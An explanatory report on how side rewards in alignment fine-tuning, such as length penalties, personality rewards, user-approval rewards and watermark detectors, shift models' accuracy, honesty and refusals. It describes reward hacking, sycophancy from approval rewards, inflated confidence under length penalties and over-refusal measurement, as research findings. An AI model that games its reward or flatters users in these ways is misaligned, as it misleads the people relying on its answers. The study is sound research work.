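# Side objectives in alignment fine-tuning and their effects on helpfulness, honesty and refusals

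## How a reward mixture trains a model, and what counts as a side objective

A large language model first learns to write by predicting text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, or alignment fine-tuning, which teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. Much of this training uses rewards, which are numerical scores for the model's answers that training tries to increase. Developers rarely use a single score. They reward correctness, helpfulness and safety, and often add side objectives, which are extra aims such as short answers that cost less to produce, a recognisable personality or replies that users will like. Because all the scores act on one model, a reward for one trait can unintentionally change others, including how helpful and honest the model is and what it refuses.

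### From base model to reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes the usual training sequence. Developers start with a base model, which can only continue text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to imitate good answers written by people and existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

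A program can score a model's solution to a mathematics problem by comparing the final answer with the correct one. There is no such check for a letter of condolence, so developers train a reward model to score it. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a neural network learns to score answers so that the difference between the two scores predicts the choice. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r is the score. If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is about 73%.

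Comparisons show which answer people preferred, but not why. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same set of comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons does not remove the ambiguity. If the answers people prefer also tend to be longer or more confident, a reward model can score answers by length or confidence and still predict people's choices well.

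The simplest way to combine several rewards is to compute a weighted sum for every answer, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, but some training recipes combine them differently. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and the predicted chance of a heart-shaped "Love" reaction 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward scored its own set of prompts, so the weights set how much each task counted in training, and no single answer received the weighted sum. One of the rewards in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for reasoning models, has no fixed weight. If an answer to an English prompt contains non-English words, it gets the lowest score in the batch minus ten. This report counts all of these as reward mixtures because one run optimises the signals together.

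### The KL penalty and the optimum

A model that maximises a learned reward without restraint tends to find its weak spots. *What to Edit Next* (2026), on a system that suggests image edits to users, gives a typical case: training on predicted clicks alone can yield malformed, overlong or repetitive text that the reward model still scores well. Developers therefore often add a charge for straying from the starting model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

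average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy (the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over answers), π₀ the model it started from, and β the price of moving away. This objective has an exact solution, which Lamparth and colleagues take as their starting point:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

In words, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β.

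Suppose two answers to a prompt start out equally likely, β is 0.25, and the answers tie on everything except a side reward that gives one of them 0.5 more. Training shifts the odds in that answer's favour to exp(0.5/0.25) = exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so its share of the pair's total probability rises from 50% to 88%. Now suppose the other answer is better and scores 0.3 higher on the quality reward. Without the side reward, training would favour the better answer by about 3.3 to 1. With it, training favours the worse answer by about 2.2 to 1. A modest side reward can therefore reverse the outcome even though the quality reward still applies.

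The same arithmetic limits what an outsider can learn from a published weight. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth and colleagues note. A weight of 0.1 may have a trivial or overwhelming effect, depending on how widely that reward's scores vary and how heavily β penalizes moving away from the starting model.

Because rewards add inside the exponential, their effects multiply. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this to predict the result of training on a mixture without running it. Given a policy trained separately on each reward, the ideal policy for a weighted sum of the rewards is a weighted product of those policies and the starting model. On small language models, for mixtures of rewards already trained on, the prediction recovered most of the reward gain of real training, often with errors about as large as the difference between two runs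 of the same recipe, so the formula is a fair guide to actual runs, at least at that scale.

The formula remains an idealisation, partly because, as Hamidieh and colleagues note, networks are finite and optimisation is imperfect. Some developers also weaken the KL penalty or drop it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, found that mathematics training could improve with a weak penalty or none. When β is zero, the formula has no penalty to limit how far the model moves from its starting point, and the result depends on when training stops.

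GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt, and many versions divide the result by the spread of scores in the group. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rufus-Air* that in a group of 16 answers with a single success, the success gets a normalized score of 3.75 whether it leads the rest by 1.0 or by 0.1. So when all the answers to a prompt tie on quality, even a lightly weighted side reward produces a full-sized update.

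### What counts as a side objective

A side objective is a reward or training target, whatever its form, that a developer adds for a purpose other than answer quality or safety.

One such purpose is provenance. A developer that wants to be able to show later that a text came from its model can reward answers in which a detector finds a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern.

Style is another side objective, and covers anything from a chatbot's personality to the language it reasons in. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was rewarded during training for keeping to one language. Its developers openly measured the spillover and, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes them, accepted "a slight degradation in the model's performance" in exchange for more readable output.

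Training for user approval rewards what people click, like or return to, usually by using a model that predicts their reaction. Length penalties save tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which takes computing time. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that its developers tightened the token limits in training to reduce deployment costs and latency. For its successor, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers set a separate length penalty for each of three reasoning modes.

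Side objectives are not sharply separate from response quality. A length penalty may both reduce cost and improve quality, because readers dislike padding too. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so user approval is partly a measure of quality. In the image-editing system, the length reward serves a clearly commercial purpose, since its character budget is fitted to the product's display, while the rewards for valid format and variety keep the model from gaming the click score. When purposes mix like this, it is more useful to ask what the added reward did than whether it counts as a side objective.

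### What developers disclose

Commercial developers use side objectives, but how much weight they give them is mostly secret. OpenAI wrote that "the set of reward signals, and their relative weighting, shapes the behavior" at the end of training. It said it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them, but it gave no numbers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) confirmed a separate reward for a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. xAI announced in November 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to optimise the "style, personality, helpfulness, and alignment" of its model Grok 4.1.

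Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that personality training is essential at the leading laboratories but not well established in the academic literature. The available evidence reflects this gap. Gizmodo, citing Grok 4.1's model card, reported that the model's two versions scored 0.19 and 0.23 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, compared with 0.07 for its predecessor (lower is better). The personality training may have caused the increase, but xAI optimised several things at once. Outsiders cannot identify the cause without a control run, which is a second training run identical except for the suspected component.

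Rufus-Air, an open recipe that Amazon researchers published in September 2026, documents eight training stages on a public base model of 106 billion parameters. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on nine million examples. The next six use reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and the last trains against a reward model. Chang and colleagues put that stage last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to game, and they wanted to expose the model to it as briefly as possible.

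This pipeline applies length penalties in two stages. In the reasoning stage, a correct answer longer than the shortest correct answer in its group can lose reward as it grows. Chang and colleagues give two reasons, a preference against needless length and "training economics", since long answers slow down a run with a fixed budget. In the final stage, the model optimises the raw reward-model score under a linear length penalty, which lowers an overlong answer's score only if that score is positive.

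The final stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on its creative-writing portion from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. These are good results for the whole stage, but Chang and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so its effect can't be separated from the rest. Their benchmarks also don't test refusals or stated confidence, although the stage aims at "concise, helpful, and harmless" answers. This is the most complete public recipe of its kind and documents the side objective in detail, but the effect on honesty and refusals is still unknown.

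### Four routes from a side reward to other behaviour

Spillover is a change in behaviour that a training objective did not target. It arises most simply when a side reward scores worse answers above better ones. Han and colleagues found that their model of "Love" reactions sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users seldom react to a refusal with "Love". Filtering such cases out of the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect. Whether that is enough depends on which reward outweighs the other, as in the worked example above.

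A side reward with a harmless aim can still encourage other features, because training raises the probability of the whole answer, including parts the developer didn't mean to reward. OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward was meant to encourage playfulness, but it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and the model mentioned them more often. To a first approximation, a trait becomes more or less common according to its covariance with the total reward, whatever the developer intended. Penalties work this way as well. Lamparth and colleagues argue that when a developer suppresses one feature that the reward model favours, optimisation shifts to others that correlate with it. In their experiment, a penalty on length made a model's answers shorter but its stated confidence too high.

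Another kind of spillover occurs when a side reward applied to some prompts changes a model's answers to others, because one set of parameters produces all the answers. The formula for the optimum seems to rule this out. It treats each prompt separately, so where a side reward is absent, the answer probabilities should stay as the other rewards would have left them. OpenAI applied its personality reward only when the "Nerdy" instructions were present, yet creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without them. The Amazon team saw a similar effect when it trained on a set of conversational prompts without first filtering out examples with missing or degenerate responses. The training noticeably damaged coding and instruction following, which that stage was not meant to change.

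Finally, when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data, a habit can persist even after they remove the reward that produced it. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a model that never launched with the "Nerdy" personality. Such reuse is routine. DeepSeek trained specialist models for separate fields and had them write training data for DeepSeek-V3.2. Rufus-Air's fine-tuning examples come from 17 public datasets, several of which contain text written by other companies' models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A quirk from one laboratory's reward mixture could therefore reach another laboratory's model, although Chang and colleagues did not look for such a case.

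### Measuring helpfulness, honesty and refusals

Developers measure helpfulness mostly by comparing answers. In Arena-Hard v2, a judge model compares each answer with one from an older model to produce a win rate. Other tests use instructions that a program can verify. IFEval, for example, has about 500 prompts with requirements such as length, format and keywords. The average score from a reward model takes even fewer resources to compute, and Han and colleagues used it to track helpfulness and safety before testing their models with users. If the same reward was used in training, the score shows that optimisation worked, but not whether people are better served.

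Honesty is harder to measure because it depends on whether a model has grounds for what it asserts, and no test measures that directly. Researchers use proxies such as factual accuracy, calibration and sycophancy. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success, so a well-calibrated model that claims to be 80% sure is right four times in five. Sycophancy tests check whether an answer changes when the user voices an opinion. These proxies can disagree. A model may know many facts but overstate its certainty about all of them, so Lamparth and colleagues recorded both stated confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers.

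Evaluating refusals requires both the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model declines, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests it declines. Either rate alone is misleading, because a model can score perfectly on the first by refusing everything and on the second by refusing nothing. Good test sets for over-refusal include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck process on a computer. The safety reward at Meta penalises harmful answers to adversarial prompts, so by design it does little to reduce needless refusals. Chang and colleagues tried to prevent over-refusal by reducing the number of training cases in the instruction-following stage where the right response was to decline, but they report no test of whether this worked.

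Suppose a developer adds a reward for friendliness, and the model then refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests where it used to refuse 90. The model may now give less weight to harm, it may recognise harm less often, or it may still decline but so warmly that the program counting refusals misses some of them. Only the first would be a change in values, if "values" means stable dispositions that guide a model's choices across many situations, including ones unlike its training prompts. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to read the answers, vary the wording of the requests, and test the model in settings where the friendly style plays no part.

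Honesty scores require the same caution. In the length-penalty experiment, accuracy on free-form questions fell while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. MMLU alone would have shown no effect, and a researcher who ran only the free-form test could have concluded that the model had lost knowledge.

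## Three rewards in one training run: what the weights control

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small open models on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. On several models, accuracy rose at first, then fell while the answers kept getting shorter and tidier. Lu and Jiang call this cross-objective interference, meaning that training on the combined score improves some objectives while others get worse.

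### What happened to accuracy

The problems came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and a fifth of them served as the test set. A program computed all three rewards, each either 0 or 1. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a final answer in the expected box and visible steps, such as two numbered items or words like "first" and "then". Conciseness required a response shorter than the average of all responses the run had produced so far, so the threshold fell as responses got shorter.

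The first version of the study, from February 2026, compared seven standard ways of combining rewards, and a later revision compared nine. The simplest is a sum with fixed, equal weights. Others adjust the weights during training, and four work on the gradients, which are the directions in which each reward would move the model's parameters. The revision tested these nine methods and the team's own on each of three models. Accuracy was the only objective that fell clearly from its peak while another improved, which happened in 19 of the 30 runs. Eighteen of those runs used two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, it happened only with the fixed-weight sum.

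Accuracy might have dropped because reinforcement learning is unstable, so Lu and Jiang also trained the Qwen2.5 base model on each reward alone. With accuracy as the only reward, it ended at 53.5% correct, with answers of about 505 tokens. With all three rewards, it ended at 35.9%, with answers of about 113 tokens. The accuracy-only model also scored 89% on clarity without being rewarded for it, compared with 99% for the model trained on all three rewards. Adding the two side rewards therefore lowered accuracy by nearly 18 points, raised clarity by ten points and made answers much shorter.

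Both of those models still finished far above the untrained base model, which solved 2% of the problems. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 started at 48% and peaked between 53% and 58%, depending on the method. It ended below where it started, between 38% and 46%, under every method that changed it noticeably.

Larger models also lost accuracy on algebra problems, with Ministral-8B falling from 74% to 51% and Llama-3.1-8B from 50% to 38%. Qwen3-8B improved on everything. Its answers shortened to about 650 tokens, whereas answers from the models that lost accuracy shortened to about 100. In a programming task, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 57% to 42% as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank to about four tokens.

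Lu and Jiang found little sign of gradient conflict, the usual explanation for losses like these, in the small Qwen models. Gradients conflict when the update that would raise one reward points partly against the update that would raise another. The cosines between the three rewards' gradients were mostly zero or positive and drifted towards zero. Methods that balance gradients directly didn't prevent the loss, and one of them, MGDA, had the largest drop on the Qwen2.5 base model, 42 points from its peak.

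The pressure to shorten answers is the most likely cause, since hard problems need some written working and the conciseness reward always favors shorter answers. A model trained on conciseness alone ended up writing two tokens per answer and solving no problems. But this explanation is inferred from the pattern across runs, and nobody has tested it, for example by keeping the length threshold fixed.

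None of these results is evidence about honesty or refusals. The mathematics runs measure accuracy, length and clarity. Lu and Jiang also used a safety dataset, but they measured "helpfulness" by word count, capped at 120 words, and "harmlessness" by a toxicity classifier's score, which was already 0.999 before training.

### The covariance rule

How can training on a total that includes accuracy make accuracy worse? The answer given by Lu and Jiang starts from the exponential formula for the optimum, applied to one small step. Let p(y) be the current probability of answer y, s(y) its combined score and η the size of the step. After the step,

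p⁺(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(η s(y))

For small η, exp(η s) is close to 1 + η s. Rescaling so that the probabilities again sum to one gives

p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) · [1 + η (s(y) − s̄)]

where s̄ is the average score. Answers that score above average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Now take any trait r, whether or not the developer rewards it, and compute its new average by multiplying each answer's r by its new probability:

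change in average r ≈ η · average of r(y)(s(y) − s̄) = η · Cov(r, s)

The last step is just the definition of covariance. At first order, then, an objective improves only if answers with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on that objective. If they tend to score lower, it gets worse, however much the developer values it. For a weighted sum of rewards the covariance splits into parts:

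Cov(r, s) = w₁ Cov(r, r₁) + w₂ Cov(r, r₂) + …

Suppose honesty has a covariance of 0.10 with a reward for preferred answers and −0.30 with a side reward, and the two weights sum to one. If the side reward has weight w, honesty's covariance with the combined reward is 0.10(1 − w) − 0.30w, or 0.10 − 0.40w. Honesty improves if w is below 0.25 and falls if w is above it. The side reward can have this effect even if it doesn't score honesty directly.

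The weight at which honesty starts to fall depends on the side reward's scale. If the developer doubles that scale, the reward's covariance with honesty becomes −0.60 and the threshold drops to about 0.14. A weight of 0.2, which is safe at the original scale, then lowers honesty.

Rewarding the trait directly also changes the sum, because a reward's covariance with itself is its variance, which can't be negative. With the original scale and a side weight of 0.40, honesty's total is −0.06. If honesty scores have a variance of 0.25, a separate honesty reward, added to the other two, would need a weight above 0.24 to make the total positive. This is why accuracy, which has its own reward, is better protected than traits that nobody scores.

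The covariance can also change sign during training, because it depends on the answers the model currently writes. Suppose a model pads its answers with invented detail. At first, its shorter answers contain fewer fabrications, so a reward for brevity also promotes honesty. Once the padding is gone, the model may shorten its answers further by cutting caveats, and the same reward at the same weight then reduces honesty. A developer who checked for side effects only in the first week would find that honesty had improved and miss the later decline.

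The rule predicted real runs reasonably well on IFEval, a test of verifiable instructions, where Lu and Jiang combined rewards for following the instructions, for length up to 150 words and for conciseness. The length reward had almost no covariance with the total, and its covariance was negative on 42% of prompts. The length reward fell by 0.04 while instruction following rose by 0.19, although the fall is hardly larger than the variation between runs.

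The rule does not explain the main finding from the mathematics runs, which is that test accuracy fell from its peak even though accuracy had a positive covariance with the total on practically every training prompt. Lu and Jiang acknowledge this and attribute it to the rule being local, since it describes one small step and a run takes hundreds. They offer a second analysis, of how the shape of the optimisation problem differs between models, but say that its key terms take too much computation to calculate for modern language models. A simpler reason may also be that the covariances come from training problems, while the drop in accuracy was on test problems. With only about 300 problems in the training set, a model could learn short answers to those without getting better at mathematics.

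So a negative covariance is a good warning sign, but a positive one is no guarantee.

### How GRPO changes what a weight means

The rule above uses the combined score directly, but GRPO first normalises it within each group of answers by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, shows how this loses information, using groups of two answers and two rewards worth 0 or 1 each. In one group, the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are (0, 1). In another, the first answer again earns neither but the second earns both, so the totals are (0, 2). Both groups normalise to (−0.71, 0.71), so an answer that satisfies both rewards gets the same training signal as an answer that satisfies one.

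Their remedy, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. The group with totals (0, 1) still gives (−0.71, 0.71), but the group with (0, 2) gives (−1.41, 1.41), because each of the two rewards contributes 0.71. GDPO then rescales these sums across the whole batch of prompts to keep them in a stable range. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that plain GRPO treats any two combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum identically, while separate normalisation generally distinguishes them.

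GDPO adds a weighting of its own, in favour of whichever reward fewer answers in the group earned. In another invented case, one of four answers to a hard problem is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and the last is long and wrong. The first three each earn a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them the same signal, 0.5. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.63 and the short ones 0.37, before the batch rescaling, because being correct was rarer in this group. On an easy problem, where most answers are correct and only one is short, GDPO favours brevity instead. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to GDPO in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, calling it "a form of implicit reward weighting".

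Plain GRPO has a worse problem with weights, since its normalisation cancels a side reward's weight whenever the answers to a prompt tie on everything else. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a case where this made training collapse. The experiment added a small prediction reward at each step of an agent's task and varied its weight across a tenfold range. The size of the normalised signal showed no trend with the weight, and training collapsed at every weight tested. GDPO avoids this fault because it applies the weights after normalising each reward, so a weight of 0.1 still shrinks the signal when the other rewards tie.

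*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that the denominator also depends on how the rewards vary together. The variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts. When a side reward tends to be high where quality is low, the two partly cancel, so the totals are closer together and GRPO divides by a smaller number, which amplifies the remaining differences. A reward on a large numerical scale can also dominate the denominator. In the paper's worked example, one of three rewards supplies 91% of the variance while being only weakly related to the others.

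GRPO can distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 2) if it stops dividing by the standard deviation. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task, the model scored 0% on following the required output format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO and 81% under GDPO.

GDPO's advantage looks smaller in other teams' tests. On four coding tests, Hu and colleagues found it within 0.2 points of GRPO on average for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion. On science questions, Liang and colleagues found it 3.5 points ahead on one small model and within a point of GRPO on two others. Both teams were promoting rival methods, so they had no reason to favour GDPO, but neither result suggests that normalisation is the main problem with reward mixtures.

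### Easy rewards and the threshold remedy

Even when rewards are normalised separately, training can favour the easiest one. Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on 40,000 competition problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing less is much easier than solving harder problems. In the run they describe in most detail, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 steps, and correctness fell as the length reward rose. GDPO recovered the lost correctness better than GRPO, but both began with the same dip.

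Lowering the length weight had surprisingly little effect at first. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, the team kept the correctness weight at 1 and cut the length weight from 1.0 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On problems from AIME, a hard high-school math competition, the share of answers over the length limit changed by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the weight reached 0.25.

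Weights can also mislead a developer about whether a score will rise or fall. In the IFEval experiment, Lu and Jiang shifted weight towards the word-count reward and cut the conciseness weight from 0.31 to 0.20, but the conciseness score rose from 0.86 to 0.96. This is possible because the score compares each answer with earlier ones from the same run.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues tested giving the easy reward only once the important one passes a threshold. An answer gets the length reward only if it is correct and within 4,000 tokens. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME and on two easier sets, AMC and MATH.

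| Training | AIME correct | AIME over limit | AMC correct | AMC over limit | MATH correct | MATH over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 57.2% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO, length always paid | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GDPO, length always paid | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 0.3% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, length paid if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 8.6% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
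| GDPO, length paid if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 3.8% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

With the ungated reward, both methods left the model worse at AIME than before training. With GDPO and the threshold, it finished 2.3 points above where it started and still kept seven in eight answers within the limit. The threshold was less impressive under GRPO, where it raised the AIME score but lowered the score on each of the other two sets by about a point. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 4.6 points that the threshold added under GDPO amount to between one and two problems, averaged over 16 attempts at each. The more useful finding may be that the length weight began to work once the team had added the threshold. Lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 then steadily let more answers exceed the limit.

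The covariance rule shows why a threshold should help. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let l be the length reward. The gated reward is c · l, and its covariance with correctness is the average of c · l multiplied by (1 − the average of c), which is never negative. The plain length reward, however, has a negative covariance with correctness if long answers to a problem are more often right. Hu and colleagues similarly reward a program for running fast only if it passes every test.

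A threshold protects only the quality it checks. With a correctness threshold, correct answers are still under pressure to be brief, and they can be as overconfident as wrong ones. There is no reason to think that such a threshold would have prevented the inflated confidence that Lamparth and colleagues found under a length penalty. To protect honesty in the same way, a developer would need an honesty score for every answer, which nobody has.

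### Adaptive weights, constraints and separate policies

A developer can let training adjust the weights instead of choosing them in advance. The February version of Lu and Jiang's study proposed a method for this called Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), which the revision renames COVER without changing the update rule. The method tracks each reward's covariance with the signal that drives the update. When a running average of that covariance falls below a target, the method raises the reward's weight in proportion to the shortfall, but it never lowers a weight.

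The February version set the accuracy target at 0.15. With that target, the revision reports 35.1% accuracy on the Qwen2.5 base model, no better than the 35.8% from fixed equal weights. A target of 0.40 gives 43.5%, but no run reached that target, so the method kept raising the weight on accuracy until it made up 74% of the total, and the answers grew longer. This suggests that putting more weight on accuracy preserves more accuracy. The timing of the weight changes may still matter a little. On IFEval, the adaptive run followed instructions better than a run fixed at the adaptive run's average weights (0.714 to 0.676), though it did worse on the word-count reward. The method slowed the gradual decline in the programming task but didn't help the summaries, which collapsed before the weights had time to change.

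Instead of weighting every objective, a developer can use constrained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which sets a minimum for some objectives, such as an average safety score of at least 0.9, and maximises the rest. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out the standard form, in which ordinary objectives keep fixed weights and each constrained objective gets a multiplier, a weight that training keeps adjusting. The multiplier grows while the model falls short of the minimum and shrinks, though never below zero, while the model meets it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty for violations, which is simpler to run, but the developer again has to work out how large the number must be.

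Constrained training seems well suited to side objectives, because "don't let honesty fall below its present level" is closer to what developers want than any weight. Results so far are mixed. Lu and Jiang tested a constrained method with accuracy as the main objective and minimum levels for conciseness and clarity. On the Qwen2.5 base model, it kept more accuracy than fixed weights did, about 44%, but its answers were several times as long. On IFEval, it followed instructions better than the other methods, scoring 0.755, but its conciseness ended at 0.58, below the required 0.85. Including a constraint in the objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model will satisfy it. These runs also set minimum levels for the side objectives, whereas a developer worried about spillover would set one for the main objective and optimize the side objectives.

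Liang and colleagues keep the rewards separate instead of adding them into one total. They train one variant of the model for each reward, plus one that learns what bad answers look like. The variants share most of their parameters, and their predictions are blended as the model writes, so a user can change the balance without retraining. The method did best overall on science questions with all three models they tried, by margins of 0.6 to 18 points. On the model with the largest gain, most of the improvement came from following the required format. Accuracy rose by two to five points over GDPO.

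### When the conflict is inside the reward model

All these remedies rely on separate scores for the competing aims, but developers often train one reward model on comparisons that mix them. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied this case in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, and their work bears directly on refusals. They trained 54 small reward models on a public set of human comparisons with separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. A third of the models were trained only on the helpfulness part, a third only on the harmlessness part, and a third on both.

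One of their tests, XSTest, pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with requests that a model should decline. The harmlessness-only models preferred the right response on 99% of the requests they should decline and 6% of the harmless ones. For the helpfulness-only models, the figures were 12% and 91%. For models trained on both, they were 86% and 64%.

Averaged over the two halves of this test, the mixed models score 75% and each kind of specialist just over 50%, so only the mixed models had learned much about telling the requests apart. Tanwar and Atanasova stress that the mixed models often fall short of the specialists, and on each half alone they do score below the better specialist. But a specialist that nearly always prefers refusing gets one half right without distinguishing between requests. The mixed models did badly on a separate set of dangerous requests, where they preferred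 the refusal only 42% of the time, against 96% for the harmlessness specialists.

A developer who trains a policy on a single reward model for both helpfulness and safety has no weight to adjust between helping and refusing. The proportions of the comparison data have already set that balance, which differs by type of request. Keeping helpfulness and safety as two rewards, as the Meta team did, at least gives the developer a number to adjust.

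Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict among the models' neurons. About half of the neurons most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off those specific to one aim lowered them by about a point or less. The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. Activity from the two specialists tended to move its harmlessness scores in opposite directions but had almost no effect on its helpfulness scores.

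These are small models, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and larger ones may have more capacity to keep the two aims separate. The study also trained no chatbot on the reward models' scores, so it doesn't show how many dangerous requests such a chatbot would answer.

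## A watermark detector added to the reward

Unlike a length penalty, a watermark reward doesn't benefit the reader. In *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yao and Liu (2024) of ByteDance added such a reward to safety training and gave it the same weight as the preference reward. The safety score rose slightly for one of their two models and fell slightly for the other.

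### Why train a watermark into a model

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way so that it can be detected as artificial. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). On 2 December, iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that the duty, text included, had taken effect that day.

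The final version of a voluntary code of practice calls for signatories to use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata plus a watermark, and to provide tools that let others check a text, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026).

A watermark can be added without training the model. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes one that the company applies while its model Claude writes, using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. But this kind of watermark depends on the software that runs the model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that software. The first draft of the code therefore suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Xu and colleagues make the same argument for their method, since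 a developer can publish the watermarked model without releasing an unwatermarked one.

### How the detector becomes a reward

The detector is a language model built like a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one score. It first learns to distinguish the original model's answers from the responses in the dataset, which Xu and colleagues treat as human-written. Training then alternates between two steps.

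1. The detector stays fixed. The language model answers prompts, the detector scores the answers, and PPO, a reinforcement learning method, makes high-scoring answers more likely.
2. The language model stays fixed. It writes a fresh set of answers, and the detector learns to score them above the dataset's responses.

The second step uses the same pairwise loss as an ordinary reward model, with "written by our model" in place of "preferred by people". When the developer combines watermarking with alignment, the reward in the first step becomes

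R = α · (preference score) + (1 − α) · (detector score)

and Xu and colleagues set α to 0.5.

Nobody chooses the watermark in advance, so it can include any feature that separates the model's answers from the reference responses, such as an often-repeated phrase or a tendency to refuse. The model moves towards the features the detector detects, and the detector then adjusts to the new answers. Under the covariance rule, this means the reward's side effects can change from round to round even if α stays constant.

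The formula also ties the two weights together, so adding the watermark weakens the preference reward. Xu and colleagues set the KL coefficient, β, to 0.1. At the ideal optimum, with the preference reward alone, scoring 0.2 higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds against it by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. With α at 0.5, the factor falls to about 2.7, and a detector score 0.2 higher for the other answer cancels the advantage. If safety falls after a developer adds the watermark, the cause may be the detector or the halved preference reward. A control run with the halved preference weight and no detector could separate the two.

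### Detection and safety on the PKU data

Xu and colleagues tested the combined reward on OPT-1.3B and Llama2-7B, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for safety training. Their closest control trains only the detector and does not tune the language model for the watermark. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random answer from the model above a random response from the dataset. It also gives the share of dataset responses that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 99% of the model's answers.

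| Model | Watermark tuning | AUC | False alarms | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | No | 0.9904 | 8.3% | 10.46 |
| OPT-1.3B | Yes | 0.9997 | 0.4% | 10.73 |
| Llama2-7B | No | 0.9864 | 17.0% | 2.946 |
| Llama2-7B | Yes | 0.9947 | 3.8% | 2.698 |

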